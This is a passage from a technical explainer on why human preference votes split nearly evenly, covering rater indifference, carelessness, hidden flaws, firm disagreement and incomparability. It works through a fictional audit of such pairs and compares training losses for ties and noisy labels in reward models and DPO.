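Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea on simulated users who each made one choice. The users had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. The training method alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and training a separate language model for each group. Asking users for the best of three responses instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained with the true groups known reached 71% to 77%, so most of the gap remained even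 though the simulation followed the method's assumptions.

Recording who gave each label helps more directly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the raters, no method that minimizes an average loss over the data can consistently estimate how much a reward gap varies between people. Ordinary reward-model training is one such method.

With rater identities and repeats, one short formula measures firm disagreement on a pair. Saravanan and colleagues score a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and show that

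persistent disagreement = average product of a rater's two votes − (average vote)².

Persistent disagreement is also twice the gap between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. It runs from 0 to 1. On the kidney pair that split 53 to 47, two people picked at random would disagree about half the time. If people contradicted themselves on about 20% of repeats, as the study's contested pairs suggest, persistent disagreement would be 2 × (0.50 − 0.20), or 0.6. An estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.08 if 100 raters each judged the pair twice, and about 0.25 if ten did.

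Raters can also reveal a firm taste without seeing any pair twice. Suppose someone judges 20 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one of similar quality, and chooses the long one 17 times. A person choosing at random would reach 17 or more about once in 800 tries. If other raters in the pool choose the short answer just as consistently, they firmly disagree about length. Researchers could run this check on MultiPref now, because it identifies its raters and averages more than 180 judgments per rater. The check would test Zhang and colleagues' verbosity explanation much better than reading the pairs would.

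This approach can find too many groups, since enough different preferences can explain any set of choices. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) addresses this by minimizing both the number of preferences and the number of choices they leave unexplained, and shows that this can recover the true number of preferences. Under this method, a second group is worth adding only if it explains many choices that the first does not.

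### Raters with no preference to report

Even if a project measures firm disagreement perfectly, some answers may not reflect any preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of such answers. For an exactly even pair with persistent disagreement of 0.6, the limit is 40%.

That limit assumes that raters without a preference pick each side equally often. If they don't, an even split can hide a strong majority. For example, 50% of raters might prefer B and 10% prefer A, and the other 40% can't choose, so they click A because it comes first. The vote is 50/50, even though raters with a preference favor B five to one. Showing each pair in both orders equally often prevents this.

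Raters without a preference may be indifferent, or they may find the responses incomparable. Saravanan and colleagues note that a form with one button for both records only the total. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't be ranked" record how many people choose each, but raters would have to understand a distinction that philosophers still argue about. A test that needs only ordinary comparisons would be safer because it wouldn't depend on raters understanding that distinction.

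### The small-improvement test

Such a test comes from an argument that the philosopher Joseph Raz made in the 1980s and Ruth Chang later developed. In Raz's sense of the word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, two things are incommensurable if they can't even be put in order. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, asks how anyone could compare careers as different as accounting and skydiving. The argument has four steps:

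1. Neither A nor B seems better than the other.
2. A+ is a slightly improved version of A, so A+ is better than A.
3. A+ still doesn't seem better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. So A and B are not equally good.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their dog has died of bloat, in which the stomach twists, and asks whether going to the vet an hour earlier would have saved it. The kinder answer says the signs are easy to miss and the owner did what they could, but it is vague about the odds. The more accurate answer says prompt surgery saves most dogs and an hour can matter. A rater wavers between them and can't say that either is better.

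The project then deletes an accidentally repeated sentence from the kinder answer. If the rater prefers the edited answer to the original but still can't choose between the edited answer and the accurate one, the rater did not value the two original answers equally. The edit has to be minor, because a major one, like adding the odds of survival, could make the kinder answer better than the accurate one whatever the rater thought before.

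With many raters, the test compares shares of votes. These invented figures show how often raters would choose the first response in each comparison:

| Comparison | Equally good | Incomparable | Edit nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinder vs. accurate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Edited kinder vs. original kinder | 90% | 90% | 51% |
| Edited kinder vs. accurate | 90% | 53% | 51% |

The last column shows why the middle comparison is essential. If raters don't reliably prefer the edited answer to the original, we can't conclude anything from the edited answer's failure to beat the accurate one.

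### Edit both responses

A rater can reliably prefer the edited answer to the original even when the original and its rival are comparable. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described semiorders, preferences in which people notice a difference in value only if it exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the kinder answer is worth 10, the accurate one 10.6 and the edited kinder one 11.2. The rater notices that the edit is an improvement because the difference of 1.2 exceeds the threshold, but can't tell either version of the kinder answer from the accurate one because each differs from it by only 0.6. The kinder and accurate answers then look incomparable, although all three answers have values on one scale.

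Editing the accurate answer as well solves this problem. If an equally noticeable edit raises it to 11.8, it is 1.8 above the original kinder answer, and the rater will see the difference. If a rater has a single threshold for noticing differences, whatever its size, and notices both edits, they must prefer at least one edited answer to the original version of the other answer.

The same check works for noisy votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds satisfy

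(edited kinder over accurate) + (edited accurate over kinder) = (edited kinder over kinder) + (edited accurate over accurate).

If each edit wins 90% of the time against its own original, the right-hand side is 2.2 + 2.2, or 4.4. At least one of the comparisons on the left must then have log odds of 2.2 or more, which is a 90% share. If both come out near 55%, no single list of scores fits, even if the original answers aren't exactly equal. With 50 votes on each comparison, the margin of error around 55% is about 14 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 55% from 90%.

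### Other reasons an edit may not matter

Opposed groups would produce the same shares, because if half the raters always put kindness first and half always put accuracy first, deleting a repeated sentence would change nobody's mind. The project should therefore run the test on raters who waver when they see the original pair again, and leave out those who firmly prefer one side.

Uncertainty is harder to rule out. A rater may suspect that one of the two backup scripts has a serious flaw but not know which. If the rater's belief about the gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6, an edit worth 0.2 raises their confidence in the edited script only from 50% to 51%. They would still prefer the edited script to its own original every time, since the edit is the only difference. The small-improvement test would then classify the scripts as incomparable even though one was much better.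 Pairs that fail the test therefore need to be rated again under better conditions before anyone calls them incomparable.

Raters' attention can also vary between the comparisons. They notice an edit easily when comparing two versions of one answer that are otherwise identical, but they may overlook it when the edited answer appears beside a completely different one. In Xing's terms, attention is high in the first comparison and low in the second, and that alone can make the log odds fail to add up. Showing raters the edit before they compare the two different answers would reduce the problem.

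Some philosophers think the argument shows only that "better" is vague. Like "bald", the word may have no sharp boundary, so that it is neither true nor false that the edited kinder answer is better than the accurate one. John Broome has defended a view of this kind. Votes are unlikely to settle the matter, since a rater would hesitate over a borderline case in the same way as over incomparable answers. The question matters less for labeling than for philosophy, because on either view the responses are not definitely equal, and so a tie is the wrong label.

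Chang thinks such items are comparable in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She supports this with the Chaining Argument. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than some terrible painter. Imagine the painter improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equals. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that this resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, where no single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and a non-heap. Elson thinks the argument fails because "is comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap".

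In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that ranges of value cannot represent parity and gives a mathematical proof. This matters for reward models that give each response a range of values, where overlapping ranges might be taken to mean "neither is better". A related limit appears when both responses are edited. Suppose one response counts as better only when its whole range lies above the other's, and both edits are improvements in this sense. Then at least one edited response must beat the original version of the other. Ranges of this kind therefore can't describe a pair in which neither edited response does so.

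### Let raters pay to avoid choosing

Economists call preferences incomplete if a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. One way to look for this is to charge people for an alternative to choosing, such as postponing the decision or tossing a coin. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for either, because picking any option immediately is just as good and free. Someone who can't rank the options may pay to avoid the responsibility of choosing. The alternative can't be free, because an indifferent person might also accept a free coin toss.

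A project could pay raters $0.50 for each choice and $0.45 for answering "I can't rank these". Indifferent raters should pick a response and take the extra five cents. But raters who find the responses incomparable might do the same, because they don't have to live with the result as someone choosing a career does. So a low rate of paid refusals would be weak evidence of indifference. A high rate would be better evidence against it, although some of those raters may only be hoping for more information, as with the backup scripts.

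No published study appears to have run the small-improvement test on AI preference data, so nobody knows how many near-even splits involve incomparable responses. A trial would be inexpensive. Each pair needs five comparisons: the two original responses against each other, each slightly improved version against its own original, and each improved version against the other original. With 50 raters per comparison at $0.50 a judgment, a pair would cost $125 and a sample of 100 near-even pairs would cost $12,500. Repeating the original comparison to find raters who waver would add $25 a pair. The trial would also need more raters if many turned out to have firm preferences.

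## Classify a batch of near-even pairs: a worked example

The checks described so far vary widely in cost, so a project on a budget has to decide which to run first. The batch below and all its results are fictional. A project has 1,000 pairs. Ten of its 20 raters voted on each pair and could not choose a tie. The votes were nearly even on 200 pairs: 75 split 5–5 and 125 split 6–4. The project recorded who cast each vote, which response was on the left and how long the rater took. It can pay for about 1,000 more judgments.

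Before collecting anything new, the project sorts the 200 pairs by content. There are 60 pairs of short factual answers, 60 of a long answer against a short one, 50 of scripts and 30 of personal advice.

### What each check should find

An asterisk marks a result that at least one other reading would also produce.

| Reading | Self-agreement | Ties | Stated strength | Decision time | Obvious pairs | Better conditions | Small improvement |
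|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Near 50%* | Many* | Slight* | Slow* | Right* | No change* | Decides the vote* |
| Careless labeling | Near 50%* | Few or very many* | No pattern* | Very fast | Often wrong | Vote moves* | No effect* |
| Hidden difference | Near 50%* | Many* | Slight* | Slow* | Right* | Vote moves* | Decides the vote* |
| Firm disagreement | High | Few* | Much better, on both sides | Fairly fast | Right* | No change* | No effect* |
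| Incomparability | Near 50%* | Few* | No pattern* | Slow* | Right* | No change* | No effect* |

Only careless labeling and firm disagreement have results that no other reading would produce. Indifference and hidden difference have the same results in every column except better conditions, so that check is needed to tell them apart.

The table also shows why careless raters have to be removed first: the vote on an evenly split pair can shift either because careful raters replaced careless ones or because better conditions exposed a hidden flaw. The review *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* likewise recommends running several checks in series, each aimed at the kind of bad data it detects best.

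### How many repeats it takes

A handbook page from the US standards institute, NIST's *Sample sizes required*, gives a formula for telling one proportion from another. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, it is

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))².

| Self-agreement levels to tell apart | Repeated judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 8 |
| 50% and 75% | 23 |
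| 75% and 90% | 42 |
| 50% and 60% | 153 |

With 23 repeats, the rule is to reject random choice if at least 16 match the earlier answer. Raters choosing at random reach 16 about 5% of the time, and raters with a true self-agreement of 75% reach it 80% of the time. (The handbook's optional correction for small samples raises 23 to 27.)

Running 23 repeats on each of 200 pairs would take 4,600 judgments, more than four times the budget, so the project has to pool similar pairs. Clayton and colleagues also pooled in their surveys, because they estimated that a separate error rate for every person and question would require about a hundred repeated answers each.

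These sample sizes are minimums, because the formula assumes that repeats are independent, but one rater's answers tend to resemble each other. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the budget needed for a significant result. On one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

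### Existing records, then obvious pairs

The project starts with the data it already has. One rater chose the left-hand response in 78% of 500 votes, although the order was random. Two others cast a third of their votes faster than the project thought anyone could read the responses. It doesn't remove them yet, because they may read faster than it assumed.

Next, all 20 raters judge 10 obvious pairs, which uses 200 judgments. Raters must get at least 8 right to stay. One of the fast raters gets all 10 right and stays. The other gets 5 and the left-clicker gets 6, so both are removed. Someone clicking at random would pass about 5% of the time, and a careful rater who gets 5% of obvious pairs wrong would fail about 1% of the time. A rater who clicks at random half the time has an even chance of passing, so some partly careless raters probably remain.

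Published projects set different limits on failed attention checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) made 9.4% of its training tasks attention tests and removed anyone who failed two or more. *DARC* (2026) describes making about 10% of all items quality checks and excluding raters who failed more than two attention checks. A fixed limit becomes stricter the longer someone works. A careful rater who fails 2% of checks has about a one in three chance of failing more than two out of 100.

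Using too few checks can also exclude careful annotators for a single slip. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, excluded an annotator who got two of three checks right. A careful person who slips 5% of the time would miss at least one of three checks 14% of the time. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) found that classifying people as inattentive after any single failure separated them from attentive people less well than stricter definitions of inattention did.

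Removing the two careless raters changes eight pairs from 6–4 to 6–2, two in each content group. The project counts these eight pairs as careless labeling, although removing two raters at random would have made the same change to about four pairs.

### Repeats with a follow-up question

Each of the remaining 192 pairs gets two repeat judgments, 384 in total, from raters who voted on it before, with the sides swapped. The rater first picks a winner, so that the answer can be compared with the old vote, and then marks the winner as much better, slightly better or about equal, or says they cannot judge. Each repeat therefore provides data on self-agreement, ties and strength of preference.

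"Cannot judge" has its own button here, whereas *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) combined it with "both bad" in a single option, alongside A, B and a tie.

| Group | Pairs | Same choice as before | Called about equal | Called much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 58 | 63 of 116 (54%) | 72% | 4% |
| Long against short | 58 | 97 of 116 (84%) | 9% | 58% |
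| Scripts | 48 | 58 of 96 (60%) | 45% | 10% |
| Personal advice | 28 | 31 of 56 (55%) | 14% | 27% |

Raters seem to disagree firmly about the pairs that differ in length. The 18 remaining raters got 176 of 180 obvious pairs right, so raters with firm preferences should repeat about 96% of their choices. Raters choosing at random would repeat 50%. The raters actually repeated 84%, which implies that (84 − 50) / (96 − 50), or 74%, of the judgments were firm.

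To convert that into a number of pairs, we have to assume that the raters on each pair either all have firm preferences or all choose at random. Under that assumption, 43 of the 58 pairs show firm disagreement and 15 are undecided. Sampling error alone gives a range of 34 to 51 for the number of firm disagreements.

### Better conditions and small improvements

Raters seem indifferent between the factual answers, but the results would be the same if they had missed a factual error. To check for this, two more raters judge each pair with a fact-check of both answers, making 116 judgments. They call 70% of the pairs about equal, so the fact-checks changed very little.

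Each factual pair now has four answers to the follow-up question, and on 43 pairs at least three of the four were "about equal". A pair that raters would call equal only a fifth of the time would meet this threshold about 3% of the time. Classifying a single pair therefore takes far fewer answers with ties than with repeats. The other 15 factual pairs stay undecided.

An engineer first picks the sounder script in each pair. Four raters who haven't seen the pair then judge it, two under the usual conditions and two with a test folder where they can run both scripts. This takes 192 judgments. The sounder script gets 54 of 96 votes (56%) under the usual conditions and 76 of 96 (79%) with the test folder.

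Suppose running the scripts raises the sounder script's share from 50% to 95% in pairs with a hidden flaw and doesn't change it in the others. An overall rise of 23 points then means that about half the pairs, or 24, have a hidden flaw.

The 56% is also higher than expected, because new votes under the usual conditions should split evenly if the old even splits were real. Some pairs may have a favorite that 75% of raters would choose, even though the first ten votes split evenly by chance. Twelve such pairs would account for the extra six points, but 12 is a very rough estimate because six points is barely more than one standard error. The last 12 script pairs stay undecided.

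Another way to recheck labels, which takes less work, is to have people review the written reasons for them. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* (2024) explained their labels on 500 items about whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed their own explanations and each other's. Fewer items kept more than one label after self-review, and fewer still after peer review. The paper concludes that what looks like legitimate variation often includes errors.

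A labeler's stated reasons are weaker evidence that a preference was real. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped each person's choice four times. Thirty-nine of them caught none of the swaps, and some justified the response they had rejected.

On the advice pairs, raters waver but rarely declare a tie, which suggests incomparability. An editor makes a small improvement to each answer. Raters then make four comparisons per pair, using fact-checks, for a total of 112 judgments. The improved answers beat their own originals in 25 and 26 of 28 votes, but beat the other answer's original in only 16 and 15. No single list of scores comes close to fitting these results.

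If we set aside the 14% of repeats that were ties and the 12% of judgments that look firm, about 21 incomparable pairs and 7 undecided pairs remain. This is the least certain of the five readings, because fact-checks don't remove a rater's doubts about what would help the person asking.

The checks used 1,004 judgments in all:

| Reading | Pairs | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 43 | Factual answers |
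| Careless labeling | 8 | All groups |
| Hidden difference | 24 | Scripts |
| Firm disagreement | 43 | Long against short |
| Incomparability | 21 | Personal advice |
| Even by chance | 12 | Scripts |
| Undecided | 49 | All groups |

Only the indifferent and careless counts refer to particular pairs. The others are estimates for a group, so we can tell that about half the script pairs have a hidden flaw, but not which ones.

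### Removing careful raters who had close pairs

The project removed raters for failing obvious pairs. If it had removed them for low self-agreement, it would have removed careful raters too. Suppose the cut-off is 60% self-agreement and each rater repeats 21 pairs. A careful rater given only factual pairs, where self-agreement is 54%, would fall below the cut-off about 70% of the time. The same rater would fall below it less than 1% of the time if given only pairs that differ in length.

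This mistake also distorts the classification. Suppose 18 equally careful raters each repeat 21 factual pairs, and the project drops the nine with the lowest self-agreement. The remaining nine would average about 63% self-agreement instead of 54%, through luck alone. The project would then estimate that 16 of the 58 factual pairs showed firm disagreement, instead of 5.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding raters whose consistency falls below a threshold, which a project can set by repeating clear-cut items. They draw the repeats at random from everything a rater has labeled, so most raters get a mix of easy and close pairs. An audit of near-even pairs contains only close ones, so a threshold set on clear-cut items would be much too strict. Inconsistency in their data also varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

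Low agreement with other raters is just as ambiguous. The hate speech study dropped a second annotator, who had passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of 0.13 with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. That person may have been careless or had a different idea of what counts as negative. It is fairer to compare raters only on the same kind of pair and to remove them only if they also mislabel obvious pairs.

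### Auditing only the pairs that split

Any batch chosen for its near-even votes will include some pairs whose votes split by chance. The figures below assume a particular mix of pairs in the full set of 1,000.

| Share who would choose the better response | Pairs in the full set | Chance that ten votes split 5–5 or 6–4 | Expected in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 | 66% | 151 |
| 75% | 200 | 22% | 44 |
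| 90% | 570 | 1.3% | 7 |

About a quarter of the batch, or roughly 50 pairs, would then be there by chance. The project found 12 of them, because only the scripts got new votes under the usual conditions. Most of the others are probably among the undecided pairs and those counted as firm disagreement. People may still firmly disagree about the pairs in the second group, but their opinions are less evenly split than the votes were.

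When a pair has split nearly evenly by chance, new votes tend to return to the true share whatever the conditions. Without the comparison group, the project would have attributed the whole rise from 50% to 79% to the test folder and counted 31 hidden differences instead of 24.

Cancer screening has a similar problem when only people with a certain result on one test take a second. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) explains that estimates of the second test's accuracy then depend on the first result and may not hold for everyone. Selection can also make data look better than it is. In a set of face images cited in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), annotators agreed much more about how positive an expression was when the analysis kept only images whose emotion they had already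 agreed on, so the higher figure doesn't describe the original task.

The audit's counts also don't cover the 800 pairs with a clear majority. In some of those, the winning response may have a serious flaw that most raters missed. Using 100 of the judgments on pairs drawn at random from all 1,000 would show roughly how often this happens.

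## Train the reward model according to the reading

The fictional project has sorted its 200 near-even pairs as well as its budget allowed and now has to train on them. Each reading needs a different target, but reducing every pair to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response would treat all the readings alike.

| Reading | What to train on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A tie, which pulls the score difference to zero | Raters value the responses equally |
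| Careless labeling | The other raters' votes | Random votes carry no information about the responses |
| Hidden difference | New judgments made under better conditions, and nothing until then | A tie would teach the model that the flaw doesn't matter |
| Firm disagreement | Separate scores for each group, or the whole spread of answers | One score can't represent opposed preferences |
| Incomparability | Only comparisons with improved versions of the same response | Both a win and a tie would be wrong |
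| Undecided | The recorded share of votes | Any other target would add a guess |

When a pair's split comes from careless labeling, the project should remove the careless votes and keep the pair. In the eight pairs that went from 6–4 to 6–2, removing the votes raises the leading response's share from 60% to 75% and the score difference that fits it from 0.41 to 1.10.

The 48 script pairs need more votes, because about half of them contain a hidden flaw and the project doesn't know which. Each pair already has two votes from raters who could run the scripts, and another eight per pair, or 384 in all, would bring that to ten. If 95% of such raters choose the sounder script, it would get at least eight of the ten votes 99% of the time. If raters are equally likely to choose either script, a given script would get that many only about 5% of the time.

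For firm disagreement, the best target depends on whether the chatbot can identify its users' preferences. If it can identify those who like long answers, the project can train one set of scores for them and another for everyone else. If it can't, a single score has to be a compromise, and the vote share is a reasonable target. Zhang and colleagues' model learns the share of raters giving each answer, which at least preserves the fact that raters were divided.

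Leaving out an incomparable pair solves only part of the problem, because the reward model still scores both responses and will rank them by whatever it learned from other pairs. In the case of the dog that died of bloat, it may be better to have the chatbot ask whether the owner wants to hear the odds.

### What a wrong target costs

A soft label is a training target between 0 and 1, such as the share of raters who chose the first response. If d is the score difference and y is the soft label, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

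loss = −y × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − y) × log sigmoid(−d).

The slope of this loss is sigmoid(d) − y, so training stops moving d once the predicted share equals the target. If y = 0.5, that happens at d = 0. An ordinary "chosen" label sets y to 1, where the slope never reaches zero, so training on that pair alone keeps increasing d.

The next table shows what some misreadings cost. It measures the average loss against the choices that attentive, fully informed raters would make.

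| True situation | Training target | Fitted difference | Average loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are indifferent | One forced vote, with training stopped at a difference of 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 90% would choose A if they saw B's flaw | A tie | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Two groups each choose their own favorite 90% of the time | A tie | 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 90% of attentive raters choose A, but a fifth of votes are random | All the votes | 1.52 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

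Carelessness looks cheap by this measure, but it also distorts the relative sizes of the gaps. With a lapse rate of 20%, the observed share is 0.8 times the true share plus 0.1:

| True share | Observed share | True gap | Fitted gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 31% |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 54% |

Large gaps shrink most because no response can get more than 90% of the votes, which caps every fitted gap at 2.20. The gap for a truly even pair stays at zero.

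### Keep ties in the training set

Developers often discard ties, which give no reason to favor either response. Chen and colleagues point out that the makers of Llama 3 dropped pairs with similar responses and trained only on those where one was "better" or "significantly better". If the training set contains only wins, nothing penalizes the model for scoring two equally good responses far apart. It may learn from other pairs that a certain kind of opening goes with better answers, then give one of the two sentences about Canberra a much higher score than the other.

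The best evidence that this happens comes from real ties. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare AI-generated videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, with ties allowed on each. They collected 182,000 comparisons and trained two reward models under identical settings, one with the Bradley-Terry loss and one with the Rao-Kupper tie model. On held-out comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable score differences. The tie model kept those differences close to zero while still giving pairs with a clear winner large ones.

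Liu and colleagues set the tie parameter by hand so that equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), another video project, uses the same value. A project whose labelers declare ties could instead estimate the parameter from its own data.

### Soft labels and tie likelihoods

The simplest way to train on a tie is to give it a soft label of 0.5. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this for video in *SoliReward*, but they built their ties from separate judgments of each video. Annotators marked each video "pass" or "fail" on a quality such as physical plausibility. The researchers paired passing videos with failing ones as wins, and with each other as ties. Adding the ties drew the passing videos' scores closer together.

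These labels come from people, but nobody compared the two videos and judged them equal. One may have barely passed while the other was excellent, in which case the 0.5 label hides a real difference. Lian and colleagues propose a test of whether a quality is suitable for such pairs. They also don't treat two failures as a tie, because two deformed figures may not be equally deformed. A "both bad" button calls for the same caution if raters use it to reject two answers without comparing them.

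A tie likelihood, the alternative to a soft label, trains the model to give a high probability to the answer "tie", using either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson formula. The soft-label loss and both tie losses pull the score difference of a tied pair toward zero, but with different strengths. The table shows the slope of each loss at a score difference of 2, with both tie models set so that responses with equal scores tie half the time.

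| Loss | Pull toward zero on a tie | Push to widen a win |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ties labeled 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Davidson | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Rao-Kupper pulls the rewards of tied responses together most strongly because, under that model, a tie is stronger evidence that the responses are close. Both tie models also keep widening the reward gap on clear wins for longer, since a response needs more than a slight lead to avoid a tie.

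Chen and colleagues tested the two tie likelihoods in direct preference optimization (DPO), where the chatbot's own probabilities serve as the reward scores. They constructed their ties by choosing responses with close scores. For translation, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and used the pair with the smallest score difference for each prompt as the tie.

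Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, made both translations and summaries worse. When the same pairs were used with either of the two tie likelihoods, the results matched DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the model stayed closer to its starting behavior. The next table shows how scores changed on held-out Chinese-to-English translations. The last two columns use the Rao-Kupper formula to sort pairs into wins and ties.

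| Training | Average gap on clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs | Clear pairs sorted correctly | Tied pairs sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |

After training on clear pairs alone, the model gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. The reward gap between nearly equal translations was often bigger than the average gap between a good translation and a bad one. The experiment shows convincingly how the losses behave, but it is weaker evidence about human ties, because the same metric defined closeness in training and testing, and half of the translation pairs were ties, a larger share than in most preference datasets.

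### When raters have to choose between equals

Forced choices also distort gaps on pairs that aren't exactly equal. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out the effect for raters who would call ties as in the Rao-Kupper model, but who toss a coin when the form has no tie button. Each response then gets half of the missing ties. If g is the true gap and θ is the tie parameter (e raised to the power of the Rao-Kupper threshold), the Bradley-Terry model learns

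fitted gap = g + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g))].

The second term always has the opposite sign to g, so it shrinks the gap. With θ = 5, the pattern is the reverse of the one that careless raters produce:

| True gap | Fitted gap, 20% random votes | Fitted gap, coin tosses on ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| 4.60 | 2.11 | 3.66 |

Coin tosses remove 44% of the smallest gap but only 20% of the largest, because raters seldom see a tie when one response is far better. A correction designed for careless votes would therefore be wrong for forced ties.

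The coin-toss assumption matters because a rater who would have called a tie may still lean slightly toward one response and follow that lean when forced to choose. If all such raters do this, the Rao-Kupper account of perception reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the fitted gap is correct without adjustment.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used HH-RLHF, a set of human choices that Anthropic released, to test a loss that adjusts for the bias. Test accuracy for a very small model rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. However, the ties behind these real choices were assumed, and the baseline was barely better than guessing.

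They also used two language models to label ties among the more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the model. They then trained chatbots on mixtures with increasing shares of these ties. As the share rose, the chatbot trained with the tie likelihood beat the one trained with ordinary DPO more often, and it won well over half the time when every pair was a tie.

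In DPO, all score differences start at zero, which is already the best possible value for a tie, so a chatbot that trains only on ties with this loss never changes. Its wins over the other chatbot therefore show that training on forced choices between similar responses made the other chatbot worse, not that it learned anything from ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human-labeled ties as their main limitation.

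### Correcting for votes that may be wrong

A project with only one vote per pair can't find and remove careless votes, but it can change the loss to allow for them. Suppose each label has a probability ε of being the opposite of what an attentive rater would have chosen. A lapse rate of 20% corresponds to an ε of 0.1.

Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε. The flip-corrected loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced for DPO in 2024, uses subtraction. Writing L(d) for the ordinary loss on the recorded winner, it is

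corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(d) − ε × L(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. The two methods sound alike, but they do opposite things to a compressed gap. Take the pair on which 90% of attentive raters would choose A and random votes have reduced its share to 82%:

| Loss, with ε = 0.1 | Fitted gap with 82% of votes for A | Fitted gap with a single vote for A |
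|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.52 | Grows without limit |
| Label smoothing | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| Flip-corrected | 2.20 | Grows without limit |

Only the flip-corrected loss recovers the true gap of 2.20. Label smoothing shrinks the gap further, so it helps limit overconfidence when each pair has one vote but doesn't correct compression. On an evenly divided pair, all three losses give a gap of zero, so neither smoothing nor flip correction can recover a preference that carelessness or a hidden flaw has turned into an even split.

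Both methods use one ε for the whole dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own. If p is the probability that an attentive rater would choose the recorded winner, then

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p).

A single label can't determine both ε and p, so the method predicts ε from features of the pair, including the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the chatbot assigns them, and the gap between their current scores. Training alternates between updating the chatbot and updating this predictor. As ε approaches 0.5, the label loses its influence, and above 0.5 the training treats the recorded loser as the winner.

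Xu and colleagues mostly tested this on simulated noise. They randomly initialized a noise model, used it to compute flip probabilities from the same kinds of features, and reversed the labels whose probability exceeded a threshold. The results below show how often a small model trained on the AI-labeled UltraFeedback data ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
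|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Flip-corrected | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Pair-specific ε | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The pair-specific method is very resistant to these flips, but they are well suited to it. Its estimated flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.95 with average response length, and a distracted rater's mistakes are unlikely to follow length so closely. The column with no added flips is a better guide to ordinary data. There, the method's ranking accuracy was almost five points higher than DPO's, but the chatbots' win rates were nearly the same, at 66.9% and 67.0%.

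The method can also treat indifference as noise. Xu and colleagues describe an ε of 0.5 as a sign of ambiguity and see it as an advantage that such pairs drop out. When two responses are equally good, dropping the pair has the same drawback as discarding a tie, because nothing then trains the reward model to keep their scores close.

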